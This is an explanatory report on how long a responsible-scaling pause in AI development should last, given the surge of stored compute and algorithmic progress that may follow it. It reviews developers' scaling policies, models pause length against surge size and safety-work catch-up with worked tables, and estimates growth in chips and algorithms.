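# How long a responsible-scaling pause should last, given the surge in AI progress that may follow it

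## What a responsible-scaling pause is and why overhang is raised against it

A responsible-scaling pause is a halt in scaling AI models because a developer lacks the protections that a dangerous capability requires. It ends when those protections are in place. Such a pause is based on a responsible scaling policy (RSP), in which a developer states in advance which capabilities require which protections. Anthropic published the first RSP in September 2023, and OpenAI published a similar document that December.

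The usual objection to halting AI development is overhang. While training is paused, chips and methods keep improving, so a developer that resumes can catch up quickly. Safety researchers may then face several months of progress in a few weeks. Critics have mostly raised this objection to long, unconditional pauses. In principle it also applies to a responsible-scaling pause, though how much it matters depends largely on how long the pause lasts.

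### Training and scaling

Developers build a frontier model, one of the most capable models of its time, in stages. The model is a network with a vast number of adjustable values, called weights, which initially encode no knowledge. In the first stage, pretraining, the model predicts each next piece of text in a huge body of writing, and the training program adjusts the weights after each batch to make those predictions slightly better. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, such as writing code that has to pass a set of tests, and the program strengthens whatever behavior scored well. Developers test the model for dangerous capabilities during this process and before release.

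Scaling means putting more computation into this process, by running more chips for longer, and using that computation more efficiently, through better algorithms. Effective compute is computation multiplied by efficiency. In an example from a footnote in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), both triple in a year, so effective compute grows ninefold. A year at twice that rate of progress would bring an 81-fold increase, because two ninefold increases would happen in one year.

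A developer can halt pretraining, reinforcement learning, the use of a model inside the company, or its release to the public. These are different kinds of pause, and a company that holds back a release while it trains the next model has not paused scaling.

### The if-then rule and its rivals

AI safety researcher Daniel Filan summarizes the core of a responsible scaling policy (RSP) as a rule that if a lab makes observation O, it pauses scaling until it implements protection P. For instance, O might be a test result showing that a model could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a biological weapon. P might then be filters that reliably block such help, and enough security to keep thieves from copying the model's weights.

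This rule doesn't fix the length of the pause. If P is ready before anyone observes O, there is no pause, but if P turns out to be very hard, the pause could last for years.

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published the best-known call for a pause, an open letter asking all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, for at least six months. Unlike a responsible-scaling pause, this one was not triggered by a particular capability. Scott Alexander's *Pause For Thought* (2023), a summary of a debate held later that year among people who worried about AI risk, describes the letter as a compromise that hardly anyone wanted, though thousands signed it. The debate's organizers could not find a participant to argue for a plain six-month pause. Most people thought the companies needed more than six months to prepare for their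 next big training run anyway, so the pause would change nothing. When it ended, the world would be back where it started, or somewhat worse off.

A moratorium goes further by binding every developer, either for a long fixed term or until someone shows that continuing is safe. The campaign group PauseAI wants the open-ended kind, and some defenders of the 2023 letter say this is what it really meant.

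Some supporters of RSPs regard them as the better-designed pause. They argue that anyone who wants a pause rather than a permanent stop must have some condition for resuming in mind, and should get that condition written into an RSP. They also argue that companies and governments should find such a rule easier to accept, since they would give up possible future gains but keep present ones. Defenders of the letter object to the word "until" because it implies that the protections will arrive, when it may turn out that nobody knows how to make the next generation of systems safe. They add that a company deciding for itself when P is good enough is under the same commercial pressure that drove the scaling. What has happened to the policies since seems to support this second objection.

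### What the developers have promised

Anthropic's first policy sorted protections into AI Safety Levels, each matched to a level of capability. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* by GovAI, an AI governance research organization, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original policy as saying that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if scaling outpaced the safety procedures.

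That promise lasted until February 2026, when Anthropic rewrote the policy. It cited a collective action problem: if one developer stops while others continue with weak protections, those others set the pace and the developer that stopped loses its ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* describes the change as the end of a binary trigger.

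In the version of its policy that took effect in July 2026, Anthropic commits to delay development in two situations. Both concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace the company's entire research staff at competitive cost, or that have helped to double the pace of AI progress. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay as needed until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make the same argument, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs. Anthropic promises no delay in a close race with at least one careless rival, the case that prompted the policy's rewrite, though it says it "would strongly consider pausing" even where the policy does not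 oblige it to.

Its chief executive, however, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though he argues that developers should slow down (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*).

OpenAI has kept more of its original rule on paper. Its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) allowed further development only of models whose risk, after protective measures, scored "high" or below, so work on a model that scored "critical" had to stop. The second version, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), commits OpenAI to "halt further development" of a model with Critical capability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement. Read literally, the halt lasts until OpenAI has *specified* protections that would meet a Critical standard, even if it has not built them. Elsewhere, however, the framework requires protections that sufficiently reduce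 the risk during development. OpenAI may also lower its requirements if a rival releases a comparably dangerous system without comparable safeguards, provided that doing so does not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and that OpenAI announces the change and stays more protective than the rival.

The halt clause came under strain in August 2026, when OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, an upcoming model, and listed the stricter controls under which it would continue developing it. Later that month, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports, the company said it was rewriting the framework because models were approaching thresholds that mostly dated from 2023. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from late September, suggests where the rewrite is heading. The company now thinks developers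 should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. That would reverse the older rule, which lets a run continue until somebody observes O.

The evidence for Google DeepMind is thinner and comes from public statements rather than the wording of its policy. Alexander lists an earlier version of DeepMind among the labs that had promised, "with varying levels of believability", to use their lead for safety when the time came. Semafor reports that by early 2026 DeepMind's chief executive, like Anthropic's, was suggesting that no single company could slow down without help from regulators.

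The first versions of responsible-scaling policies tied a pause mainly to what a developer saw in its own models. Under the current versions from Anthropic and OpenAI, a pause also depends on what rivals are doing.

### The overhang objection

In Alexander's account of the objection, AI progresses because researchers learn to build it in cleverer ways and because hardware gets faster and cheaper. A pause might slow the research slightly, since researchers would have fewer large models to test their ideas on, but it would not slow the hardware improvements at all. When the pause ends, every company rushes to use the hardware that arrived during it, and progress that would have been spread over six months comes in one jump. Gradual progress seems safer, because developers can find and fix problems in relatively simple systems before they build more powerful ones. If so, a pause that replaces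 gradual progress with sudden progress would do harm.

At Anthropic's illustrative growth rate of ninefold per year, a developer that paused for a year would return to nine times the effective compute it had when it stopped, if chips and algorithms improved exactly as they would have without the pause. After a six-month pause it would have three times as much, and after two weeks about 9% more. These are upper limits, because a pause would probably slow some of the inputs, and the developer may need a long time to use the rest.

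Participants in the 2023 debate also worried about how a long pause would end. Nora Belrose argued that as countries outside the pause caught up, political pressure to lift it quickly would grow, making a gradual exit difficult. Matthew Barnett thought that an indefinite pause would either collapse, releasing the whole overhang at once, or need ever harsher international pressure to hold.

The complaints that a six-month pause would be useless and that it would create overhang are hard to reconcile. If companies need those six months to prepare their next training run anyway, the pause delays nothing and creates hardly any overhang. If it does delay training, it creates some overhang but is no longer useless. Overhang depends on how long a pause keeps a developer from doing something it would otherwise have done, which can be much shorter than the pause itself.

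A pause does, however, give researchers more time for safety research. Alexander agrees but thinks a pause starting on an arbitrary date wastes much of this time, because researchers learn more from advanced models. He describes a "surgical" alternative, in which the leading developers wait until just before AI becomes dangerous and then stop for as long as their lead over less careful rivals allows. An RSP pause has similar timing, and Anthropic's current promise to delay only while it has a significant lead makes the length similar too.

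### Filan's challenge

Filan asked why he had never heard the overhang complaint made about RSPs, since they also stop scaling and later let it resume, and chips and algorithms improve in the meantime. He considered that people might expect RSP pauses to be shorter or less serious, but thought this was incidental to how RSPs are structured. In the discussion that followed, he argued that overhang counts against unconditional pauses if and only if it counts against RSPs. He allowed that RSPs might be worth it on balance, and wished someone had written a piece that admitted this drawback and argued that they were.

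Most replies to the overhang objection were about how long the pause would last. An RSP matches precautions to risks, so a lab whose safety work keeps up never has to pause, and one that falls behind can use its newest models to catch up faster. The person who made this argument acknowledged that RSP pauses would have to be shorter "by many months or years" for the objection not to apply, and suspected that labs believe they would be, "although not for amazing reasons". Given the figures above, that requirement looks about right, since a pause of five months instead of six would still leave most of the overhang in place.

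Another reply was that a developer could pause again. If progress after the restart outran what the lab could handle, the same rule would require it to stop a second time, whereas nobody has said what should happen after a fixed six-month pause ends. This is an advantage over a fixed term, though not over a moratorium that lasts until safety is shown. Pausing again also depends on noticing the problem in time. Anthropic's 2024 policy called for a full assessment after every fourfold rise in effective compute or six months of accumulated post-training improvements. The compute trigger comes sooner when progress speeds up. The current policy relies more on the calendar, with risk reports every three to six months and a separate analysis within 30 days of finding that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds. These are deadlines for publication, and internal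 testing may well run ahead of them, but if progress were four times its normal speed, a second pause that came a month late would come after another four months' worth of ordinary progress.

The bluntest reply came from a participant who called the overhang complaint self-serving and guessed that labs expect their RSPs never to constrain the business in a way that matters. Another participant pointed out that people with no ties to any lab had also made the overhang argument. Critics of Anthropic's early policy similarly worried that its security conditions amounted to a checklist the company could complete whenever it chose, so the policy would never stop it from scaling when it wanted to. Events have since weakened the claim that labs will never stop. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports a two-week halt in some reinforcement learning,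 and Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports a six-week delay to the start of Anthropic's next training run. Both are far shorter than the pauses people have in mind when they object to a moratorium.

The best reply may be about timing. A pause when models pose little danger adds the risk of a surge and removes almost no other risk, but a pause after evidence of a serious and immediate danger can lower the total risk even though a surge follows. Someone can therefore consistently oppose an immediate pause because of overhang and still support an RSP. Filan's point still holds, since supporters of RSPs need to count the surge as a drawback.

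### Two questions about length

The dispute conflates two limits on the length of a pause. The maximum is the longest pause that keeps the surge small, which depends on how much progress builds up each month and how fast developers can use it afterwards. The minimum is the time safety work needs to cover both the danger that triggered the pause and the surge that follows.

An RSP addresses only part of the second question. The pause ends when P exists, and P is designed for the capability observed before the halt. Neither Anthropic's promise to delay nor OpenAI's halt clause limits how fast scaling may resume. A developer could meet its own condition, restart, and within weeks have models that P was not designed for. A fixed six-month pause would meet the floor only by chance.

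The shortest pause that gives a developer time to build protections may be longer than the longest pause that avoids an unmanageable surge. For example, if the protections take two years to build and any pause over six months leads to an unmanageable surge, no pause length will work. The developer then has to change something else, such as how quickly it scales after the pause or how much progress accumulates during it.

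## Calculating the surge from the length of a pause

The size of the surge after a pause depends on how much of the missed progress developers can make up. *Cruxes for overhang*, a blog post from AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, describes two simple possibilities. In one, capabilities catch up with the level they would have reached without the pause, so a two-year pause ends in a jump of two years' progress. In the other, progress resumes at its old rate from where it stopped, and each later advance arrives two years late. The post puts the truth "somewhere in the middle, but I don't know where".

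The model below is this report's own illustration and covers the whole range between these possibilities. Its inputs are round numbers chosen to show how the results change, not estimates.

### From months paused to speed

The unit is a month of normal progress, meaning the improvement in capabilities that developers would make in a month if nobody paused.

A pause of T months initially sets developers back by T months of normal progress. Some of that progress builds up anyway, as better chips, new data centers and untried research ideas. If f is the share that builds up, developers restart with fT months of progress that they have yet to turn into better models. The other (1 − f)T months are lost, perhaps because researchers needed larger models to learn from. Developers catch up fully if f = 1 and resume at the old rate if f = 0.

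Developers need time to use what they have stored, since they have to train and test new models. Suppose they use it evenly over a release period of R months, while also making the R months of progress they would normally make in that time. They then make R + fT months of progress in R months, so the speed multiple is:

m = (R + fT) / R = 1 + fT/R

By the end of the release period, T + R months have passed since the pause began, and developers have made R + fT months of progress. The difference, (1 − f)T, is the lasting delay.

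For example, in a six-month pause with f = 0.8 and R = 6, developers store 4.8 months of progress. In the six months after the restart they make 10.8 months of progress, 1.8 times the normal speed, and end up 1.2 months behind where they would have been without the pause. The table uses the same f and R for pauses of other lengths.

| Pause (months) | Stored progress (months) | Speed multiple | Lasting delay (months) |
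|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| 6 | 4.8 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| 24 | 19.2 | 4.2 | 4.8 |
| 60 | 48 | 9 | 12 |
| 120 | 96 | 17 | 24 |

Some of these lengths match real cases. Six weeks is the delay Anthropic announced in 2026, and six months is the pause the 2023 open letter asked for. Five years is the pause in Plan A, which Gan (2026) summarizes in *Agreements Have a Clock*. Under that proposal, the United States and China would stop frontier development at the level of top human experts in 2035 and restart in 2040. A ten-year pause would probably need an international agreement too. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind Plan A, estimates that a pause in the United States alone could last about a year before China caught up, while an international one could last years and potentially decades.

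The speed multiples are easier to understand as growth in effective compute. At Anthropic's illustrative growth rate, effective compute triples in a normal six months. In the six months after a six-week pause, it would grow about 3.7-fold, a difference a safety team might hardly notice. It would grow about sevenfold in the six months after a six-month pause, about a hundredfold after a two-year pause, and almost 20,000-fold after a five-year pause.

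The last column shows that overhang completely cancels the delay from a pause only if f = 1. With f = 0.8, each month of pausing leaves capabilities 0.2 months behind where they would otherwise have been, however long the pause lasts, so a five-year moratorium still delays them by a year. The drawback of such a long moratorium is that developers then go through four and a half years of progress in six months.

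The result depends heavily on f. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* describes the scenario that critics have in mind, a worldwide five-year ban followed by very rapid growth until capabilities are back on trend. In that scenario f = 1, so with R = 6 the speed multiple m is 11 and there is no lasting delay. According to the post, progress would more likely resume at a similar or slower rate, which would put f near zero and m near 1.

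### The longest pause that keeps the surge small

Rearranging the formula for m gives the longest pause that keeps the surge below a chosen speed:

T = (m − 1)R / f

If safety researchers, testers and governments can cope with progress at up to 1.5 times its normal speed, the longest tolerable pause with f = 0.8 and R = 6 is 0.5 × 6 / 0.8 = 3.75 months. With f = 0.2 and R = 24, it is 0.5 × 24 / 0.2 = 60 months, or five years. Pauses of such different lengths can lead to the same surge because its size also depends on how much progress builds up and how quickly developers can use it.

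The formula can also be used to calculate how much shorter than a moratorium a responsible-scaling pause must be. This margin is the length of the moratorium minus the longest tolerable pause, so calculating it requires estimates of f and R. With f = 0.8 and R = 6, a pause would have to be about 56 months shorter than a five-year moratorium to keep the speed multiple, m, at 1.5. A three-year pause would give a multiple of 5.8, and even a six-month pause would give 1.8. With f = 0.2 and R = 24, the required margin is zero, so overhang is no reason to prefer the shorter pause.

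Using the same inputs for both pauses may also overstate the surge after the moratorium. When one company pauses, the rest of the industry keeps buying chips and publishing research. A moratorium on everyone would remove much of the demand for AI chips and might drive away investors and researchers, so f could be lower. But for a five-year moratorium to keep m at 1.5 with a six-month release period, f would have to be much lower, at most 0.05.

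The limit of 1.5 is a judgment, and people disagree about how much harm faster progress does. AI Impacts argues that smoother progress gives governments, standard-setters and auditors more time to prepare. It adds that time is most useful to safety researchers when models are close to being very dangerous, a stage that a surge could shorten.

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, assumes that a dangerous model adds risk every month it is in use, and that developing a stronger one adds risk according to how far capabilities advance, regardless of how fast. A surge can then lower the total risk, because developers spend fewer months at each dangerous level. Gan's scenario covers the 18 months in which AI goes from automating software engineering to outperforming top human experts at almost everything. In that scenario, a 12-month pause at the start lowers the chance of catastrophe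 by almost five percentage points, even if safety researchers learn nothing during the pause. A pause that starts after about month 13 raises the chance, because a more dangerous model is in use while developers wait.

Gan notes that the favorable result might not hold if risk rose more than in proportion to speed, and calls this "the overhang worry". A limit on m makes sense mainly for people who share that worry. The worry seems reasonable, because precautions tied to the calendar, such as regular risk reports, fall behind when progress speeds up.

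### The shortest pause that lets safety work catch up

The protection deficit, D, is how far safety work lags when the pause begins, measured in months of normal progress. *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* argues for RSPs partly because they create urgency around key protections. That urgency should help keep D small.

By the end of the release period, developers will have advanced R + fT months beyond the point where they paused. Safety work has to cover all of that as well as the original deficit. It has T + R months in which to do so, and each month of it makes k months of normal progress safe. The pause is long enough if:

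D + R + fT ≤ k(T + R)

If safety work keeps pace with normal progress (k = 1), R cancels and the condition becomes T ≥ D / (1 − f). This means the lasting delay, T(1 − f), must be at least as long as the deficit. With a deficit of three months, the pause must last at least 15 months if f = 0.8, but only 3.75 months if f = 0.2.

Fifteen months is surprisingly long for a three-month deficit. A developer that followed its policy literally would restart after three months, once it had protections for the capability that triggered the pause. With f = 0.8, it would have stored 2.4 months of progress by then. After the restart, safety work would keep up with normal progress but not with the stored progress, so safety work would be 2.4 months behind at the end of the release period.

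The developer could then pause again, as some defenders of RSPs suggest. A second pause of 2.4 months would leave a deficit of 1.92 months, a third would leave about 1.5, and so on. The pauses would eventually total 15 months, but the speed multiple would never exceed 1.4. This is an advantage over a single 15-month pause, which would triple the speed of progress for six months. However, models would repeatedly get ahead of their protections, by up to 2.4 months the first time, and the developer would have to notice and stop each time.

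The result is very sensitive to the safety rate. When k is greater than f, the general formula for the shortest sufficient pause is:

T = (D + (1 − k)R) / (k − f)

With D = 3, f = 0.8 and R = 6, a safety rate of 1.2 requires a pause of 4.5 months. A rate of 1 requires 15 months, a rate of 0.9 requires 36, and a rate of 0.85 requires 78. A modest error in estimating safety researchers' productivity could therefore change the required pause from months to years. At rates well above 1, the formula can give zero or less, because safety work would close the deficit during the release period even without a pause. The developer would still have to wait D/k months before restarting, because it would lack the protections its policy requires until then.

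If k is at or below f, no pause is long enough. Each extra month of pausing adds k months of safety work, but it also adds f months of stored progress that safety work will have to cover later. When k equals f, the two cancel, so pausing doesn't change the deficit. When k is lower, a longer pause increases it. With k = 0.5, f = 0.8, D = 3 and R = 6, safety work is 7.8 months behind at the end of the surge that follows a six-month pause, and 24 months behind after a five-year one. To close the deficit, the developer would have to make safety work more productive or let less progress build up during the pause.

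### When no length works

The table compares the shortest sufficient pause with the longest tolerable one for high and low values of f and R. As before, m is held to 1.5, the deficit is three months and k = 1.

| f | R (months) | Shortest sufficient pause (months) | Longest tolerable pause (months) | Workable lengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 6 | 15 | 3.75 | None |
| 0.8 | 24 | 15 | 15 | 15 months only |
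| 0.2 | 6 | 3.75 | 15 | 3.75 to 15 months |
| 0.2 | 24 | 3.75 | 60 | 3.75 to 60 months |

The stored share matters more than the release period here because it affects both limits. Lowering f from 0.8 to 0.2 makes the shortest sufficient pause four times shorter and the longest tolerable pause four times longer. Lengthening the release period raises only the upper limit, at least when k = 1.

In the first row, a single pause could still work if something other than its length changed. A pause of 3.75 months would be enough if the deficit were at most 0.75 months (about three weeks), or if safety work ran at a rate of about 1.23 instead of 1. A 15-month pause would also work if the developer and everyone else could tolerate three times the normal speed afterwards.

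If most progress keeps accumulating during a pause, short pauses suit developers that have nearly finished their protections. An RSP can help if it gets developers to start work on those protections early. A developer that starts only when the pause begins is much more likely to find that no pause length is right.

Rivals can also limit how long a pause lasts. The AI Futures Project estimates that a pause in the United States alone can last only about a year. If that is right, a 15-month pause isn't possible, even with a release period of 24 months.

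Gan finds a similar conflict in a more detailed model, where a regulator promises both to cap the monthly risk of catastrophe and to delay no milestone by more than 12 months. Without any safety research, the most capable model in the scenario would pose about 57 times the permitted risk. Bringing it under the cap takes at least 17.2 months, even if the company devotes all its computation to safety. The company has 30 months, the 18 that development takes at full speed plus the 12 of permitted delay. But if safety research is less than about 0.57 times as productive as Gan assumes, the minimum exceeds 30 months and no policy can keep both promises. Nobody has measured that productivity, and Gan takes the scenario's other main inputs from the AI Futures Project's judgments, so the 0.57, like the figures in the table, isn't an estimate. Still, finding the conflict in both models suggests that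 it isn't just a product of the simpler one's assumptions.

### What AI-accelerated research would change

The model treats growth as linear, the stored share as constant and the release as even. These simplifications are easier to defend for recent AI progress than for a period in which AI systems do most of the research.

Linear growth means that every month of normal progress counts the same. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) offers some support for this. It uses a measure from METR, an organization that tests AI capabilities: the length of software task, in human working time, that AI can complete half the time. That length doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, while the computation used for research and training also grew at a steady rate. Task length grows exponentially, but the model here is linear in the sense that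 each month adds about the same number of doublings. Under the paper's theory, halving the growth rate of computation would halve the growth rate of task length. A test of part of this theory on two families of models found that task length rose with training computation in a roughly straight line on logarithmic scales, over about four orders of magnitude of computation, with some leveling off at the top.

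But Whitfill and colleagues assume that computation, not research labor, limits algorithmic progress. This rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve their own software so fast that progress accelerates without more chips. If AI research labor did drive progress, a month near the end of the process could add far more capability than a month near the start. In Gan's 18-month scenario, capabilities take about 15 months to cover the first half of the range and only three to cover the second. Being three months behind would therefore mean a small gap in capabilities near the start, but a gap of half the range at the end.

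The stored share, f, could rise or fall. A pause may interrupt feedback loops that speed up AI progress. AI Impacts lists several: AI tools help with research, AI products bring in revenue and useful data, and better models attract investors and talented staff. The more researchers depend on new models, the more a pause would slow their work, which would lower f, especially in a long pause. But if a pause stops only the training of new models, developers could use existing ones to generate and test ideas, so f might stay high or even rise. Strict rules would not stop all progress. The AI Futures Project proposes requiring companies to spend all their computation on serving customers during a pause, but acknowledges that they might prepare training data in advance and that human researchers would keep making models cheaper to run.

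Developers are also unlikely to use up the stored progress at an even rate. *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research*, a post from the same 2023 debate about pausing, assumes that developers use up a fixed percentage of the remaining overhang each year, so the surge is fastest at the start. If they follow that pattern and use 95% of the stored progress within six months, the speed multiple after a six-month pause with f = 0.8 would begin at about 3.4 instead of holding steady at 1.8. After a two-year pause, it would begin at about 10.6 instead of 4.2.

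The same post describes how AIs that do research could shorten the release period. Once a developer finishes training a model, it can use the same chips to run many copies of the model. A developer with more chips can run more copies, and if the copies do AI research, they find the remaining software improvements faster. A longer pause would then both increase the stored progress and shorten R, so the speed multiple would grow more than proportionally with the length of the pause.

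Gan's scenario gives an idea of the size of this effect, since it combines growing computation with AI that speeds up research. Gan calculates that if the leading country pauses for 36 months at the start of the 18-month period, it finishes at month 39.6. It makes 18 months of normal progress in 3.6 months, five times the normal speed, which is close to the 5.8 that the linear model gives with f = 0.8 and R = 6. The two estimates differ more for other pause lengths. Gan's formula for catching up implies that the same progress would take about 11 months after a one-year pause, an average of 1.6 times normal speed, compared with 2.6 in the linear model. After a five-year pause it would take just under a month, an average of almost 19 times normal speed, compared with 9 in the linear model.

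If AI systems do much of the research, the table of speed multiples may overstate the surge after a short pause and understate it after a long one. These figures are for a developer that resumes research with its usual share of a much larger stock of chips, but it could use a smaller share. Computation quadruples in a year in the scenario, so a company that starts a year late could follow its original path at the original speed by devoting an eighth of its computation to capability research instead of half.

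## Estimating how much progress is stored during a pause

The stored share, f, depends on how much of the AI industry's normal work continues during a pause. To estimate it, take the inputs to AI progress one at a time and weight each by its part in the growth of effective compute. The inputs multiply each other, so the weights come from logarithms. If an input grows by a factor g in a normal year, and effective compute grows by a factor G, the input's weight is:

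w = ln(g) / ln(G)

Let c be the fraction of an input's normal growth that continues during the pause. f is then the sum of w × c over all inputs. In Anthropic's illustration, where computation and algorithmic efficiency both triple in a year, each has a weight w of one half. If computation kept growing normally during a pause while algorithms improved at half their usual rate, f would be 0.75.

### Chips, chip prices and money

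The research group Epoch AI tracks most of these inputs. Its *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that the computation used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of four to six. A halt to large training runs stops this growth by definition, but the stock of chips that developers could use for training keeps growing.

Epoch AI estimates that the world's installed AI computing power tripled in 2025 and that OpenAI's grew about fourfold. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch*, a blog post from the second quarter of 2026, estimates that the world total doubles every seven months (3.3-fold growth a year). Growth may be slowing. The computing power of chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. If sales keep growing at that rate, installed computing power will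 eventually do the same.

Training runs have grown faster than the stock of chips, so the difference has to come from longer runs or from developers giving a single run a bigger share of the chips. Neither builds up during a pause. A developer could give a run a bigger share after the pause, but it could also have done that before, and presumably had reasons not to.

Chip price-performance, the computing power that a dollar buys, has grown 49% a year since 2023, doubling every 1.7 years. Nora Belrose, arguing against a long pause in 2023, assumed a doubling every 2.5 years, which would make chips 16 times as good for the money after a ten-year pause. At the current rate, they would be about 54 times as good. Over a six-month pause, the gain would be 22% instead of 15%. The 22% is an average, and actual gains come in spurts. Price-performance was nearly flat until mid-2024 and then roughly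 doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips, so a short pause might miss such a jump or include all of it.

Higher spending contributes more to the growth in training computation than better chips do. The cost of training a frontier model has risen 3.5-fold a year. Combined with the 49% annual improvement in chip price-performance, that gives 5.2-fold growth, close to the fivefold growth in training computation that Epoch measures. Spending and price-performance are the reasons developers have more chips, so giving them their own weights would count the same growth twice.

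Spending would probably continue through a short pause. A case study of Anthropic from August 2026, listed in Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on computing power. A long moratorium might put investors off, and buyers might then keep taking chips at today's rate without increasing their orders. A stock of chips that triples in a year is growing at any moment at a rate of about 110% a year, so flat deliveries would multiply it by 1.55 in six months instead of 1.73. On a logarithmic scale, that is 80% of normal growth. Over five years, flat deliveries would multiply the stock by 6.5 instead of 243, or 34% of normal growth. If investors lost enthusiasm, the surge would therefore be only a little smaller after a six-month pause, but it could be much smaller after a five-year one.

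### A shortage of chips that keep arriving

Few chips are idle in 2026, although the word "overhang" suggests that many are. Second Thoughts describes demand exceeding supply as people run AI agents for hours at a time. Rents for four-year-old Nvidia H100 chips had been falling but have begun to rise sharply, because customers can use every available chip, old or new.

A pause frees some chips, but other work soon takes them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, gives the best measurement of this. In the week after the company tightened its controls on Astra in August, computing power for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59%, while the amount for other models rose by 17%. Because the other models started with a much larger allocation, that increase offset about 85% of the fall. OpenAI comments that computing power under new controls "will naturally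 be channeled into alternative uses". These controls covered only one class of models. A halt to all training would leave fewer alternative uses inside the company, though customers would presumably take up much of the remaining computing power.

The shortage therefore keeps the idle stock small, but it doesn't stop new capacity from arriving. A gigawatt-scale data center takes about two years to build, so almost any that opens during a six-month pause was under construction when the pause began. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, OpenAI reportedly rents most of its chips on long-term contracts, which keep them in its fleet for years. Suppliers don't seem to be slowing down either. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped twice as much computing power in TPUs (Google's AI chips) in the third quarter of 2026 as in the second.

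If anything, the chip shortage makes deliveries harder to stop, because other buyers are waiting to take any orders a developer gives up during a pause. That developer would have fewer chips when it resumed work, but the industry as a whole would have just as many. For a pause of weeks or months, it seems reasonable to assume that the industry's stock of chips grows as usual.

The shortage of memory chips could slow growth later on. Second Thoughts cites a forecast that AI will use most of the world's memory chip output in 2026 and 69% in 2027, which leaves less and less capacity to divert from phones and laptops. But the shortage would slow progress with or without a pause. Chips would then have a smaller weight in f, and algorithms would have a larger one.

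### How fast algorithms improve, and what researchers need to improve them

The best-known estimate of algorithmic progress, which Longterm Wiki repeats, is that the computation needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months, with a 95% interval of five to 14 months. At that rate, efficiency would grow 2.8-fold a year, with a range of 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold across the interval.

Some estimates of software progress are much higher. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), from Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, assumes that AI software has recently doubled in efficiency every three months, or 16-fold a year. It counts more as software than the familiar estimate does, including data, fine-tuning and techniques that let a model think for longer before it answers. Even so, the assumption is hard to reconcile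 with two others in the same paper, that effective compute grows about tenfold a year and that software accounts for half of progress. Together, those imply that software improves about threefold a year, close to the familiar estimate.

Newer evidence points to an acceleration but doesn't show how much of it is algorithmic. In November 2026 OpenAI published its models' pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that this loss had been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the previous four years. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artifact of measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts it.

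Even if the curve is right, algorithms are not improving seven times faster than before. Larger training runs also lower the loss, and as Anthropic's chief science officer Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, the loss leaves out everything a model learns from reinforcement learning. Models improved quickly by other means during the years when the loss curve shows slow progress. *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, from the Chinese news site IT之家, gives an example from Kaplan's article. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but GPT-4o scored 127 and o1 scored 142.5 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many tests into one score.

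The amount of progress stored also depends on how much researchers need large experiments to find better algorithms. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), writes that "meaningful algorithmic progress tends to correlate with access to compute", and he sees new algorithms largely as discoveries made while scaling up. If the computation causes the discoveries, a pause in large runs would slow research too. But companies with good algorithms also find it easier to raise money for chips, which would produce the same correlation. And a developer that pauses its large runs still has its compute, which it can use to run more small experiments.

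Forethought reports a survey in which the AI 2027 team asked AI researchers how much their work would slow down with a tenth of the computing power. The researchers' answer was about 40%, though this was their opinion and they had never experienced such a cut. If they are right, algorithmic progress would continue at about 60% of its usual pace even after a severe loss of experiments.

How much progress a pause stores probably depends on the kind of research. METR (2026) notes that people can cheaply test improvements in post-training, in running models, and in getting more out of existing ones. Learning how a new pretraining method performs on a frontier model may take millions of dollars of computation. But small experiments can still produce useful pretraining ideas. METR's example is the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The record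 is under two minutes, yet the contest produced Muon, a training method that developers have since widely adopted. During a pause, researchers would mainly lack proof that such ideas still work at a large scale, and they could get it soon after the restart.

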